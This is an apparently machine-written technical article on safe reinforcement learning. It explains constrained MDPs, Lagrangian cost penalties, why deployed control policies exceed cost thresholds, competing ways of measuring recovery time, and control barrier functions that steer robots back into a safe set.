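# Recovery after constraint violation in deployed safe control policies

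## Cost thresholds, violations and what recovery can mean

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some measured harm under a limit. The harm might be collisions, an excessive drug dose or unstable voltage on a power grid. A deployed system sometimes still exceeds the limit, and recovery is the return to below it. How quickly the system recovers depends on its design and on which quantity people compare with the limit.

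The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action from what the system observes, and is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, which measures progress on the task, and a *cost*, which is positive when something unsafe or unwanted happens. An *episode* is one run of the task from a start state to its end.

One example is the "Car" robot from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot has two independently driven wheels and earns reward by driving to a series of goal positions. Circles on the floor mark hazards, and each step inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the *cost threshold*, written d, is 25, so the robot may spend up to 2.5 percent of its steps in hazards. The benchmark's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang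 and colleagues, 2023), kept both the robot and the threshold.

### The constrained problem and the price of cost

The standard model of such a task is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Writing J_R for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C for its expected total cost, the problem is:

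maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The expectation runs over everything random, including the layout of the floor, which changes with every episode.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. If it is too small, the robot learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, it may learn nothing useful. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically. The adjustable penalty is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, and training maximizes reward minus λ times cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of violating the constraint and give its update rule, in which α is a small step size and λ never goes below zero:

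λ ← λ + α (J_C − d)

Suppose a robot can drive a straight route, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 60 per episode, or a detour around the hazards, with a reward of 14 and a cost of 10. Take α = 0.001 and start at λ = 0.06. The straight route scores 20 − 0.06 × 60 = 16.4 and the detour scores 13.4, so the robot drives straight. Its cost is 35 above the threshold of 25, so λ rises by 0.035 to 0.095, and after one more such episode to 0.13. The straight route now scores 12.2 and the detour 12.7, so the robot takes the detour. The detour's cost is 15 below the threshold, so λ falls to 0.115, and the straight route again scores higher.

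Real training oscillates in the same way, usually more slowly, because a network needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of these oscillations and notes that the policy remains in violation if the multiplier adjusts too slowly.

The two routes tie at λ = 0.12, and the best compliant policy uses both. Driving straight in 30 percent of episodes gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and a return of 15.8, more than the detour alone returns. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies in a CMDP may have to randomize.

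In the usual set-up, the penalty weight λ shapes the policy only during training. If the designer deploys the network alone, no mechanism remains to increase the penalty when costs rise.

### Three things people call a violation

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The most important difference for recovery is whether the constraint applies to a state, to the total cost of an episode or to the average cost over time.

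A state is unsafe if it lies outside the *safe set*, the set of states that satisfy the safety requirement. For the robot, the safe set is every position outside a hazard. If the robot enters a hazard at step 400 and leaves at step 412, it has recovered after 12 steps and incurred 12 units of cost, well within its limit of 25. It can drive out because Safety Gym's hazards are only marks on the floor. In other settings, a system may be unable to recover from some states. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms assume every state is reachable from every other, which is false when a system cannot recover on its own after a catastrophe.

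*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a constraint that requires the state to remain in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. A run that leaves the safe set even once counts as a failure, even if the state later returns. A limit on expected cost may imply very little about this probability. The chance of ever entering a hazard is at most the expected number of steps inside one, so a threshold of 0.05 on that number would cap the chance at 5 percent, but a threshold of 25 gives no cap.

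**An episode whose total cost exceeds d** stays in violation until it ends, because costs are never negative and the total can't fall. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) builds its method on this fact. Suppose d is 25 and a robot's 26th unit of cost arrives at step 700 of 1,000. The episode is then in violation for its last 300 steps. Careful driving is still worthwhile because it can hold the excess at 1 instead of 40, but the robot can't comply again until the next episode, when the count restarts at zero. A method that aims to keep the total under d therefore has to act early, which it can do by tracking the *remaining budget*, d minus the cost so far.

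**A running average above d.** An average can fall again, because new cheap episodes dilute an old expensive one. How soon it falls depends on the averaging. Let the robot run nine episodes at cost 20, one at 100, and then go back to 20:

| Quantity compared with 25 | Value after the bad episode | Episodes until it is back at 25 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the latest episode | 100 | 1 |
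| Average over all episodes so far | 28 | 6 |
| Average over the last ten episodes | 28 | 10 |

The robot behaves identically in all three rows. If the bad episode had come after ninety good ones, the average over all episodes would have risen only to about 21, which would not have counted as a violation.

Averages also let good episodes offset bad ones, which theorists call error cancellation. Four episodes with costs of 100, 0, 0 and 0 average 25, so they meet a threshold of 25. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes two ways to total the violations. One is a signed sum, which subtracts the 25 units saved in each of the last three episodes from the 75 units of excess in the first, giving zero. The other counts only the excess, giving 75. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov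 Decision Processes*, do not regard such offsetting as safe in practical applications. That seems right if a violation means a robot hits someone, but less obviously right if it means wasted electricity. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved that a multiplier-based algorithm can keep even the stricter sum growing more slowly than the number of episodes while it learns.

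### Why a policy that met its threshold in training exceeds it later

A constraint on expected cost permits some high-cost episodes. The robot that drives straight in 30 percent of episodes meets the constraint exactly, although each of those episodes has a cost of 60. Its ten-episode average exceeds 25 whenever it takes the straight route four or more times, which happens in about 35 percent of ten-episode stretches. The policy still satisfies the constraint during those stretches, and the average comes back down without any corrective mechanism. A count of the recoveries a mechanism produced should therefore subtract the number expected by chance.

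Trained policies show the same pattern. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran finished policies for 100 simulated episodes each, with d = 25. On a task in which a simpler robot drives to goals among hazards, policies trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Three other algorithms earned far more reward on that task, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, so they met neither standard. Step-by-step plots for policies from another algorithm show that cost built up over substantial parts of the highest-cost navigation episodes. This is mildly encouraging for recovery, since a slow build-up leaves time to intervene.

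Estimation error is another cause. A training algorithm has to estimate the true expected cost from samples. If a robot drives straight in 40 percent of episodes, for a true expected cost of 30, it would still pass a ten-episode test, with an average cost of 25 or less, about 38 percent of the time.

Learned predictions of future cost add further errors. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that algorithms which learn from stored past experience produce biased value estimates. The title of *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) refers to the dangerous kind of bias, since a policy trained on cost predictions that are too low will look safer than it is. Tetteh and Fleming's experiments also have a mismatch between the learned predictors, which discount later costs, and the threshold, which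 applies to the undiscounted total.

These errors are large enough to matter by the end of training. Ray and colleagues found that CPO's average excess over the cost threshold on the Car tasks was 36 percent of an unconstrained algorithm's, and they attribute CPO's failures to approximation error. For their two Lagrangian methods, the figure was about 2 percent or less. Ji and colleagues found worse results on the Car robot's goal task with sparser hazards, where four of the eight constrained algorithms they tested ended above the threshold. Those four had mean costs between about 27 and 62, compared with about 60 for the unconstrained algorithm. A policy that ends training above the threshold enters deployment already in violation, so to recover, it would have to meet the constraint for the first time.

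All of this can happen even when deployment conditions match training conditions perfectly. Often they differ, which is called *distribution shift*. The floor may be slipperier, or the hazards denser. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards for the simpler robot while holding their algorithm's settings fixed. As the number rose from one to four to eight, the return hardly changed, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. They ran only one training run per hazard count, and the result for two hazards broke the trend, so these numbers give only a rough size of the effect. Compliance itself may also fail to transfer. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found that policies for simulated diabetes treatment that were compliant in training frequently violated safety requirements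 on unseen patients.

Recovery depends on what caused the violation. A run of bad luck ends by itself, but if the floor permanently has more hazards, the expected cost stays elevated until something in the system changes.

### What can still change after deployment

A *fixed policy* has frozen weights (the numbers in its network that training adjusts) and does not receive its past costs as input. It still reacts to what it observes, so the robot can steer out of a hazard it has entered. But its expected cost per episode is constant under given conditions. If more hazards on the floor raise that cost from 25 to 40, it stays at 40 unless the floor changes back or something outside the policy, such as a *shield*, intervenes. A shield is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces those whose predicted cost or risk is too high.

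Other policies have *fixed weights but an adjustable input*. Sootla and colleagues supply the remaining budget as an extra observation, so the robot can learn to drive boldly with 20 units left and cautiously with 2. They also show that a single policy can serve a range of starting budgets. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) supplies the multiplier instead and keeps updating it while the policy runs.

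The two routes show why that helps. With λ fixed below 0.12 the robot always drives straight, and above 0.12 it always takes the detour, so no fixed λ guarantees that it drives straight in 30 percent of episodes. Updating λ after every episode does produce this mixture, because each straight episode raises λ by 0.035, each detour lowers it by 0.015, and these changes balance only when 30 percent of episodes are straight. The robot therefore meets its threshold over the long run without any change to its weights.

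*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) applies the idea to software that saves energy in a mobile network but degrades service somewhat. Each training episode uses a fixed multiplier value, so that a single neural network learns a range of behaviors. In operation, the method measures the loss of service, compares it with the operator's target and adjusts the multiplier accordingly.

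An adjustable input can only select among behaviors the network has already learned. If a new floor raises the cost of even the detour to 30, λ increases indefinitely and the robot never satisfies the constraint.

A *policy that keeps learning* can get past that limit, because it updates its weights and might discover a third route. *CSPO* (2026) studies such policies, though during training, and compares the average episode cost of each epoch (a block of training) with d. But learning is slow. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps of Car driving, or 30 full episodes, per batch. On that schedule the weights change once every 30 episodes, whereas a multiplier input can change after each episode and a shield can act at every step. Ray and colleagues also observe that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them, so a robot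 that recovers this way keeps running into hazards while it learns to avoid them.

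## How recovery time is measured

Comparing a shield that acts at every step with a multiplier that changes after every episode requires a common definition of recovery time. In the basic definition, recovery time runs from the start of a violation until the measured cost is back at or below the threshold. This definition doesn't specify which cost to measure, how many episodes to average, or how to treat a system that recovers and then violates the constraint again. Published measures differ on these points, and they come from training runs, simulations and formal logic rather than from deployed control policies.

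### One record, several recovery times

Suppose the Car robot, with its threshold of 25, finishes seven episodes with costs of 20, 40, 35, 24, 30, 22 and 21. A violation starts at episode 2, and the cost first drops back below 25 at episode 4, two episodes later. Episode 5 has a cost of 30, which is a *relapse*, a new violation soon after a recovery. The relapse ends at episode 6.

An operator who watches the average cost of the last three episodes sees compliance later. From episode 3 to episode 7, that average is 31.7, 33, 29.7, 25.3 and 24.3, so it first complies at episode 7. It peaks at episode 4, when the raw cost first complies.

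Two common summaries leave out time. The *violation rate* is the share of episodes above the threshold, here 3/7, or 43 percent. The *excess cost* is the average amount above the threshold, with compliant episodes counted as zero, here (15 + 10 + 5)/7 = 30/7, or about 4.3. Shuffling the seven episodes would change neither number, so neither measures how fast the robot recovered. The two summaries can also rank robots differently on safety. A robot with a cost of 26 in every episode has a higher violation rate than this one (100 percent) but a lower excess cost (1).

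### Clocks that start when the cost exceeds the threshold

*Time to safety*, from *CSPO*, is the measure closest to the basic definition. It counts the training epochs from the first one whose average episode cost is above the limit d to the next one at or below it. In *CSPO*, an epoch is 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of Car driving, so a time to safety of 3 epochs means the robot drove for about 60 episodes before its average cost returned to the limit or below. The measure may miss a violation that begins and ends within one epoch.

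Two other measures accompany recovery time. Violation frequency is the share of epochs above the threshold, excluding the first 30 percent of training, when even a good algorithm has had little chance to learn. Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it. This is useful because a robot can always recover by standing still. But the ratio misleads when returns are near zero or negative. One tested algorithm ended with an average return of −1.36 on a task in which the Car robot has to press buttons. A robot that improved from −1.5 to −1.2 during its recovery would get a ratio of 0.8, which looks like a 20 percent loss.

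Within an episode, the natural equivalent is the length of a run of consecutive costly steps. The clock starts when the robot enters a hazard and stops at the first step without cost. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, build a training measure from such runs:

1. Find the longest run of costly steps in each trajectory and divide it by the trajectory's length.
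2. Keep the highest of these values in each batch of trajectories.
3. Average over the batches.

Eckel and colleagues compare two trajectories of similar total cost, one with a longest unsafe run of 8 steps and the other with a longest run of 3. Divided by an episode length of 50 steps, the maximum in their test environment, those runs would score 0.16 and 0.06. They argue that a long stay in the unsafe region does more harm than a few brief entries near its edge, and that the brief entries also give the algorithm more information about where the edge is. They compute the measure separately for each third of training, so that a safer final phase does not lower the average for a dangerous start, and they also average over only the worst batches.

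Since the measure keeps only the longest run, an episode with ten runs of 8 steps gets the same value as an episode with one. A robot that left the hazard after 8 steps also gets the same value as one that was still inside, 8 steps into a run, when the episode ended.

### Clocks that start when conditions change

If the floor becomes slippery on Monday and the robot's cost exceeds the threshold on Wednesday, an operator may want to count recovery time from Monday. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) counts from the equivalent point for systems that classify images, such as images of tissue samples from a succession of hospitals. The cost is the error rate, and the threshold is 0.20. Recovery time runs from the onset of the drift, which the experimenters know because they created it, to the first step at which the error rate is at or below the threshold.

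Taken literally, this definition fails for slow changes. If the error rate is still acceptable when the change begins, the recovery time is zero, no matter how high the error rate rises later. An easy fix is to look for a recovery only after the error rate has exceeded the threshold.

A bigger problem is that the published results don't fit the definition, by which a recovery time of 210 steps requires 210 consecutive steps above the threshold. For a baseline that only raises alarms, Lamaakal and colleagues list a recovery time of 210 on the hospital images but only 46 steps above the threshold in the whole stream. For their own controller, they list a recovery time of 62 and no steps above the threshold. They must have computed at least one of these quantities differently from how they describe, so the recovery times give at most a rough ranking of the methods.

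Their systems may also abstain by handing a case to a human. The error rate then covers only the cases the system keeps, so a system that handed over everything would count as recovering immediately. To prevent this, the safety requirement includes a minimum share of cases the system must handle itself. A measure for robots needs the same kind of requirement, because otherwise an emergency stop would score better than every other method.

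*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also counts from the change in conditions, but it stops the clock when performance reaches a target at or after its worst point within a fixed window following the change. If conditions changed after episode 1 of the seven-episode record, the worst point is episode 2, the cost is back within the limit at episode 4, and the recovery time is 3 episodes. Had episode 5 cost 45 instead of 30, it would have been the worst point, and the clock would have run to episode 6. A recovery therefore counts even if a relapse follows, unless the relapse is worse than the original drop in performance. This measure can't be computed live because the worst point is known only when the window closes.

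Measured recovery time depends a good deal on the choice of target. Wibowo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on a grid-navigation task, changed the conditions after episode 250, and let learning continue for another 150 episodes. The recovery target was a success rate of 0.90, but two of the algorithms had averaged only about 0.81 and 0.73 just before the change, so they had to perform better than before to count as recovered.

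The success rate was a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode could change it by at most 0.02. After one of the changes, DQN's success rate fell to a low of 0.17 on average. Getting back to 0.90 from there takes at least 37 episodes, even if the learner succeeds every time. The smoothing also makes sudden damage hard to see. The study's measure of immediate impact compares the last value before the change with the first one after it, so it cannot exceed 0.02 in size, and none of the reported results do.

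### Detection delay

A mechanism that responds to a measured violation can't start until someone or something has noticed it. *Detection delay* is the time from the change in conditions to the first alarm. Recovery time, counted from the same moment, is the sum of several delays: the time until the cost exceeds the threshold, the time until the monitor notices, the time until the mechanism acts, and the time until the action lowers the cost. (An early-warning monitor may notice before the cost exceeds the threshold, which shortens the sum.)

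Fast detection alone does little to shorten recovery. On the hospital images, the baseline that only raises alarms had a detection delay of 22 steps and the full controller had one of 20, but their listed recovery times were 210 and 62. Even if those recovery times are doubtful, a two-step difference in detection delay can hardly explain the gap between them.

Delay also affects when recovery is detected. In those experiments, the correct labels arrived 50 steps late, so any measured error rate described the system as it had been at least 50 steps earlier. A real recovery would take as long to show up in the error rate as a real violation.

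Proving compliance takes even longer. The controller of Lamaakal and colleagues treats the system as safe only if an upper bound on its error rate, the measured rate plus a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate, is below 0.20. With 100 labels and a 5 percent allowance for the bound being wrong, their formula gives a margin of about 0.25, so the system would fail the test even if all 100 predictions were correct.

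A robot that records its own cost doesn't have to wait for labels, so most of the measurement delay comes from averaging. In the seven-episode record, the first full three-episode average above 25 is at episode 3, one episode after the violation began. The average returns to compliance three episodes after the raw cost first does.

### Staying recovered

Every clock so far stops at the first good reading, so the recovery at episode 4 counts in full even though it lasted one episode. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can also require a recovery to last. A simple requirement in this language is that a voltage must return to its normal range within two seconds. In *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) use the logic to require that, after a violation, a system comply again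 within a time α and then keep complying for at least a time β. (This α is unrelated to the step size of the multiplier update.) The first property is called *recoverability* and the second *durability*.

If both limits are two episodes, the robot fails the requirement after the violation at episode 2. That violation ends in time, at episode 4, but the robot then complies for only one episode. The violation at episode 5 ends after one episode and the robot complies for the two remaining episodes, so it passes.

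Chen and colleagues grade a system by a set of recoverability and durability pairs, none of which is better than another on both counts. The set could include both a return within one episode that lasts three episodes and a return within four that lasts twenty, because the first is faster and the second lasts longer. This seems right, since the better choice depends on the application. A follow-up, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), points out that an older measure, time robustness, covers only the speed of recovery and not its durability. It then poses a control problem where the goal is to maximize both.

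The required period of compliance, β, should be long enough to exclude lucky streaks by a bad policy and short enough that a good policy usually passes. If β is too long, good policies appear slow to recover. For example, the robot that drives straight in 30 percent of episodes needs no fixing, but it would take 16.5 episodes on average to produce five compliant episodes in a row. The engineer can choose β by running the policy under normal conditions and counting compliant episodes.

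Under such a rule, recovery can also occur before anyone can confirm it. With β set to two episodes, the robot in the seven-episode record recovers at episode 6, when lasting compliance begins, but nobody can confirm the recovery until episode 7.

### How long a running average takes to recover

Averages over the whole history need separate treatment, because they can stay in violation long after the behavior that caused it has stopped. Suppose the average cost over the first n steps is c, which is above d, and from then on the cost per step is c′, which is below d. After m more steps the total cost is nc + mc′. The average complies once this total is no more than (n + m)d:

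nc + mc′ ≤ (n + m)d

Collecting the terms in n on one side and those in m on the other gives n(c − d) ≤ m(d − c′), and so

m ≥ n(c − d)/(d − c′)

The numerator is the accumulated excess, and the denominator is the amount by which each later step reduces it. The formula also works with episodes in place of steps. The seven episodes have a total cost of 192, which is 17 more than 7 × 25. If the robot continues at 21 per episode, each episode reduces the excess by 4, so it needs 17/4 = 4.25 episodes, or 5 in practice. The all-time average therefore meets the limit at episode 12.

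Applied to the same record, the stopping rules give these recovery times:

| Rule for stopping the clock | Clock starts | Clock stops | Recovery time in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode cost at or below 25 | Episode 2 | Episode 4 | 2 |
| Episode cost at or below 25, at or after the worst point | Episode 1, the last before the change | Episode 4 | 3 |
| Two compliant episodes in a row, dated to the first | Episode 2 | Episode 6 | 4 |
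| Average of the last three episodes at or below 25 | Episode 3 | Episode 7 | 4 |
| Average of all episodes at or below 25 | Episode 2 | Episode 12, if costs stay at 21 | 10 |

The all-time average is the worst measure of recovery after long violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, and a robot runs for 100 episodes at a cost of 40 before dropping to 20 for good. It has accumulated an excess of 1,500, which shrinks by 5 per episode, so the average needs 300 more episodes to comply, although the robot has been under the limit since episode 101. Policies that overcorrect also get shorter recovery times. A policy that dropped to 10 would need 100 episodes, and one that dropped to 24 would need 1,500. A policy that settled at exactly 25, where a constrained optimum often lies, would never count as recovered.

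Averages that drop old episodes or give them less weight avoid this. If the average covers the last w episodes and the cost drops from c to c′, it meets the limit d after w(c − d)/(c − c′) episodes, which is always less than w. With a ten-episode window, the robot whose cost drops from 40 to 20 needs 7.5 episodes, or 8 in practice. An exponential average might instead add 90 percent of its old value to 10 percent of the latest cost after each episode. It starts 20 above the new cost of 20, and this gap shrinks by a tenth per episode. The gap takes 14 episodes to fall to 5 or less, which brings the average within the limit of 25.

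The all-time average is the right choice where harm accumulates. For example, a patient who has had too much of a slowly clearing drug, or a machine that has used up its yearly energy allowance, has to make up for the earlier excess. In other cases, an average over a short window or the raw cost is better.

### Violations that outlast the record

Some violations are still going on when the observations end. Their recovery times are *censored*, meaning that only a lower bound is known. The definitions in *CSPO* and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* give no value in this case because they require a moment of recovery, and none was observed.

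Wibowo and colleagues assign a run that never reaches the target a recovery time equal to the full length of the window, 150 episodes in their experiments, and assign zero to a run that never needed to recover. This keeps failures in the data, but the averages can be misleading. Several of their mean recovery times, each over five runs, are exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes, which are the means that would result if one, two or three of the runs never recovered and the others needed no recovery. If so, a reported mean of 30 episodes describes one run that failed to recover and four that had nothing to recover from, and no run took close to 30 episodes.

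Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and their standard answer is a survival curve. Here it would show, for each length of time, the estimated share of violations that have not yet ended. Suppose a robot has eight violations. Six end after 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 10 episodes. The other two are still going on when observation stops, one after 5 episodes and one after 20. The Kaplan–Meier method builds the curve step by step, and at each recovery it multiplies the current share by the fraction of violations still under observation that did not end then:

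| Episodes since start | Still under observation | Ended now | Share not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.88 × 5/7 = 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.63 × 4/5 = 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 × 1/2 = 0.17 |

The violation that was cut off after 5 episodes counts as under observation for those 5 episodes and then drops out of the calculation. Half of the violations end within 4 episodes, and about one in six lasts longer than 20. Dropping the two unfinished violations would give a mean of 4.2 episodes, and treating them as ending when observation stopped would give 6.3, but both figures are too low. The true mean can't be estimated from this record without guessing how long the last violation went on.

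The method assumes that the end of observation is unrelated to how the violation was going, which is often false in deployment. If operators switch a robot off when it looks unable to recover, they remove the violations that would have lasted longest, and the curve will be too optimistic. A crash that makes recovery impossible is an outcome and belongs in its own count. A reset at the end of an episode also belongs in its own count, because the reset, not the policy, returns the robot to a safe starting position.

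### What averages hide

Averaging over violations makes a policy with many trivial violations look better than it is. A policy with a single violation of 40 epochs has a mean time to safety of 40. If it had nine more violations of one epoch each, the mean would drop to 4.9, although the policy would spend more time in violation. Trivial violations are common when a policy's cost is near the threshold. If its expected cost is exactly d and half of its epochs exceed d by chance, violations last two epochs on average, even without a recovery mechanism.

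A count of separate violations would show how often an algorithm relapses, but such counts are easy to misread. *CSPO* reports a "number of violations" for each algorithm. For FOCOPS, an older algorithm, that number averages 201 on the Car robot's goal task, and the mean time to safety is about 40 epochs. Two hundred separate violations of that length would take some 8,000 epochs, but the training runs had 500. The number must therefore be a count of epochs in violation, so readers have no direct figure for how often the algorithm relapsed.

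Averaging cost over training runs can hide a violation. Researchers usually repeat training from several random starting points, called seeds. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and at some epoch four of five runs have a cost of 18 and the fifth has a cost of 50. The mean is 24.4, so a plot of the average cost shows compliance even though one run is at twice the limit. If the costs stay the same, the plot will never show the violation. Measuring each run's recovery time before averaging is better, though the spread still matters. On a simulated swimming task, FOCOPS had a mean time to safety of 77.5 epochs with a standard deviation of 76.1. Since recovery times can't be negative, a spread that wide suggests that some runs recovered fairly quickly and others took far longer than the mean.

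Recovery time is even harder to read from a composite score. Wibowo and colleagues combine it with average performance, performance at the end of the window and the size of the rebound. One of their algorithms, A2C, scored 0.72 after a change in its starting positions and 0.45 after the obstacles began to move, even though its mean recovery time was longer after the first change (120 episodes against 90). The score may be a fair summary of how well a system adapts, but it is unsuitable for comparing recovery speeds.

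### What a recovery report should state

A reader who wants to compare two systems needs enough detail to recompute the recovery times under a different rule. The simplest way to provide it is to publish the cost of every episode, or of every step if the mechanism acts that fast. Failing that, a report should state:

- the cost it measures, the threshold, the unit of time and the averaging window;
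- what starts the clock and what stops it, including how long compliance has to last;
- the length of each violation, or a survival curve, with unfinished violations, crashes and resets marked as such;
- the number of relapses, and the period within which a new violation counts as one;
- the detection delay, if the time of the change in conditions is known;
- how often the same policy exceeds the threshold, and for how long, when conditions have not changed;
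- the reward lost during recovery and the share of the time that the system spent stopped or under human control.

In the seven-episode record, cost is totaled per episode without averaging, and the threshold is 25. Violations began at episodes 2 and 5 and lasted two episodes and one episode, respectively. The first recovery held for one episode, and the second had held for two when the record ended. The largest excess over the threshold was 15. The record contains no rewards and only one episode from before the first violation, with a cost of 20, so it can't show how much reward the robot lost by recovering or whether chance alone would have produced the recovery.

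## Steering a system back into its safe set

A robot that has driven into a hazard can drive out again within the same episode, but the episode's total cost can't fall. If the safety requirement concerns the state, a designer who knows the system's equations of motion at least roughly can use control theory to bound the recovery time before deployment. The evidence is mostly proofs and simulations, plus one experiment on physical robots.

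### Barrier functions and exponential return

A *barrier function* h assigns every state a number that is zero or positive exactly when the state is in the safe set. For a robot that must stay out of a circular hazard, h can be the distance in meters to the hazard's edge, with a minus sign when the robot is inside the hazard. A robot 1 meter inside the edge has h = −1.

The controller permits only actions for which h changes at a rate of at least −αh:

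dh/dt ≥ −αh

This α is a rate per second, unrelated to the step size of the multiplier update. With α = 1, a robot 2 meters outside the hazard may approach it at up to 2 meters per second, and a robot 10 centimeters outside may approach at up to 0.1 meters per second. At the edge, the robot must not move inward. Inside the hazard, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the robot must move outward, at 1 meter per second or more when it is 1 meter deep.

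*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) generalizes this rule by replacing αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. For many machines the rule is a linear inequality in the action, so a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. The paper mentions that controllers using the same kind of optimization ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

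To see how fast the robot gets out, multiply both sides of the rule by e^(αt) and rearrange. The product h·e^(αt) can then never decrease, which gives

h(t) ≥ h0·e^(−αt)

where h0 is the starting value. From h0 = −1 with α = 1, the robot is at most 37 centimeters deep after 1 second and 14 after 2. It takes up to 4.6 seconds (the natural logarithm of 100) to close 99 percent of the gap.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) describes the same behavior using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Outside the safe set, −h is such a quantity, so the state approaches the set asymptotically, but there is no guaranteed arrival time. A robot that does only the minimum the rule requires keeps getting closer to the edge of the set without reaching it, so by the basic definition of recovery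 time it never recovers.

### Return by a deadline

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Correct Composition of Coordinated Behaviors Using Control Barrier Certificates*, change the rule so that the required speed falls off more slowly near the edge:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·sign(h)·|h|^ρ, with γ > 0 and ρ between 0 and 1

With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a robot 1 meter deep still has to move outward at 1 meter per second. At a depth of 1 centimeter, it has to move at 0.1 meters per second, ten times the speed the exponential rule requires at that depth.

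The bound on recovery time takes two lines. Write w = −h for the depth, which is positive outside the safe set. The rule makes w fall at a rate of at least γw^ρ, so by the chain rule

d(w^(1−ρ))/dt = (1−ρ)·w^(−ρ)·dw/dt ≤ −γ(1−ρ)

The quantity w^(1−ρ) starts at |h0|^(1−ρ) and loses at least γ(1−ρ) every second. It therefore reaches zero no later than

T = |h0|^(1−ρ) / (γ(1−ρ))

For h0 = −1, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, T is 2 seconds. As ρ approaches 1, the rule becomes the exponential one and T grows without limit.

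A designer can also start from a deadline and solve for γ. Halving the deadline to 1 second requires γ = 2, and the robot then has to start at 2 meters per second. Li, Wang and colleagues used the bound this way for teams of robots that had to come within communication range before starting a new formation. In a test with nine physical robots, every required link was in place in time. The same mathematics applies to recovery from a safety violation, although these transitions were planned.

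In practice, the power rule can cause chattering, or rapid switching between approach and retreat, because the required speed changes infinitely steeply at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the policy keeps pushing toward the hazard and the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. At h = 0.0001 the rule permits an approach at 0.01 meters per second, which carries the robot to h = −0.0004 before the next update. The rule then requires 0.02 meters per second away from the hazard, which carries the robot back to h = 0.0006. The robot moves only about a millimeter each time, but its motors reverse 20 times a second.

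Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, get the robot back in finite time by keeping the exponential rule but aiming at a point a distance r inside the safe set. The robot never quite reaches that point, but it crosses the edge on the way, after at most (1/k)·ln((r − h0)/r) seconds, where k has the same role as α. With k = 1 and h0 = −1, aiming 16 centimeters past the edge returns the robot within 2 seconds. Its starting speed is slightly higher, 1.16 meters per second instead of 1. In their simulation, a robot with limited speed started from ten random positions outside its target region and was inside by the 6-second deadline every time.

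A deadline is only an upper limit, and systems often recover earlier than they need to. In *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) instead prescribe a curve for h from its starting value up to zero at a chosen time. They tested this on a simulated car that started 16 units short of its required following distance and had 15 time units to restore it. The car's control effort, the sum of its squared accelerations, was about 25 percent lower than under the power rule and about 65 percent lower than under a fixed-time rule, whose deadline doesn't depend on the starting depth.

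The saving comes from staying in violation for as long as the deadline allows. That makes sense if the danger comes at a known moment, such as when two cars merge, but the saving is not worth it if every second of violation does harm.

### Limited force and states of no return

All of these bounds assume that the system can move as fast as the rule requires. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 meters per second needs at least 2 seconds to return from 1 meter outside the safe set. Under the power rule with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it would have to drive at top speed for the first 1.5 seconds, and the last 25 centimeters could take another second. Recovery could therefore take 2.5 seconds, although the bound is 2 seconds.

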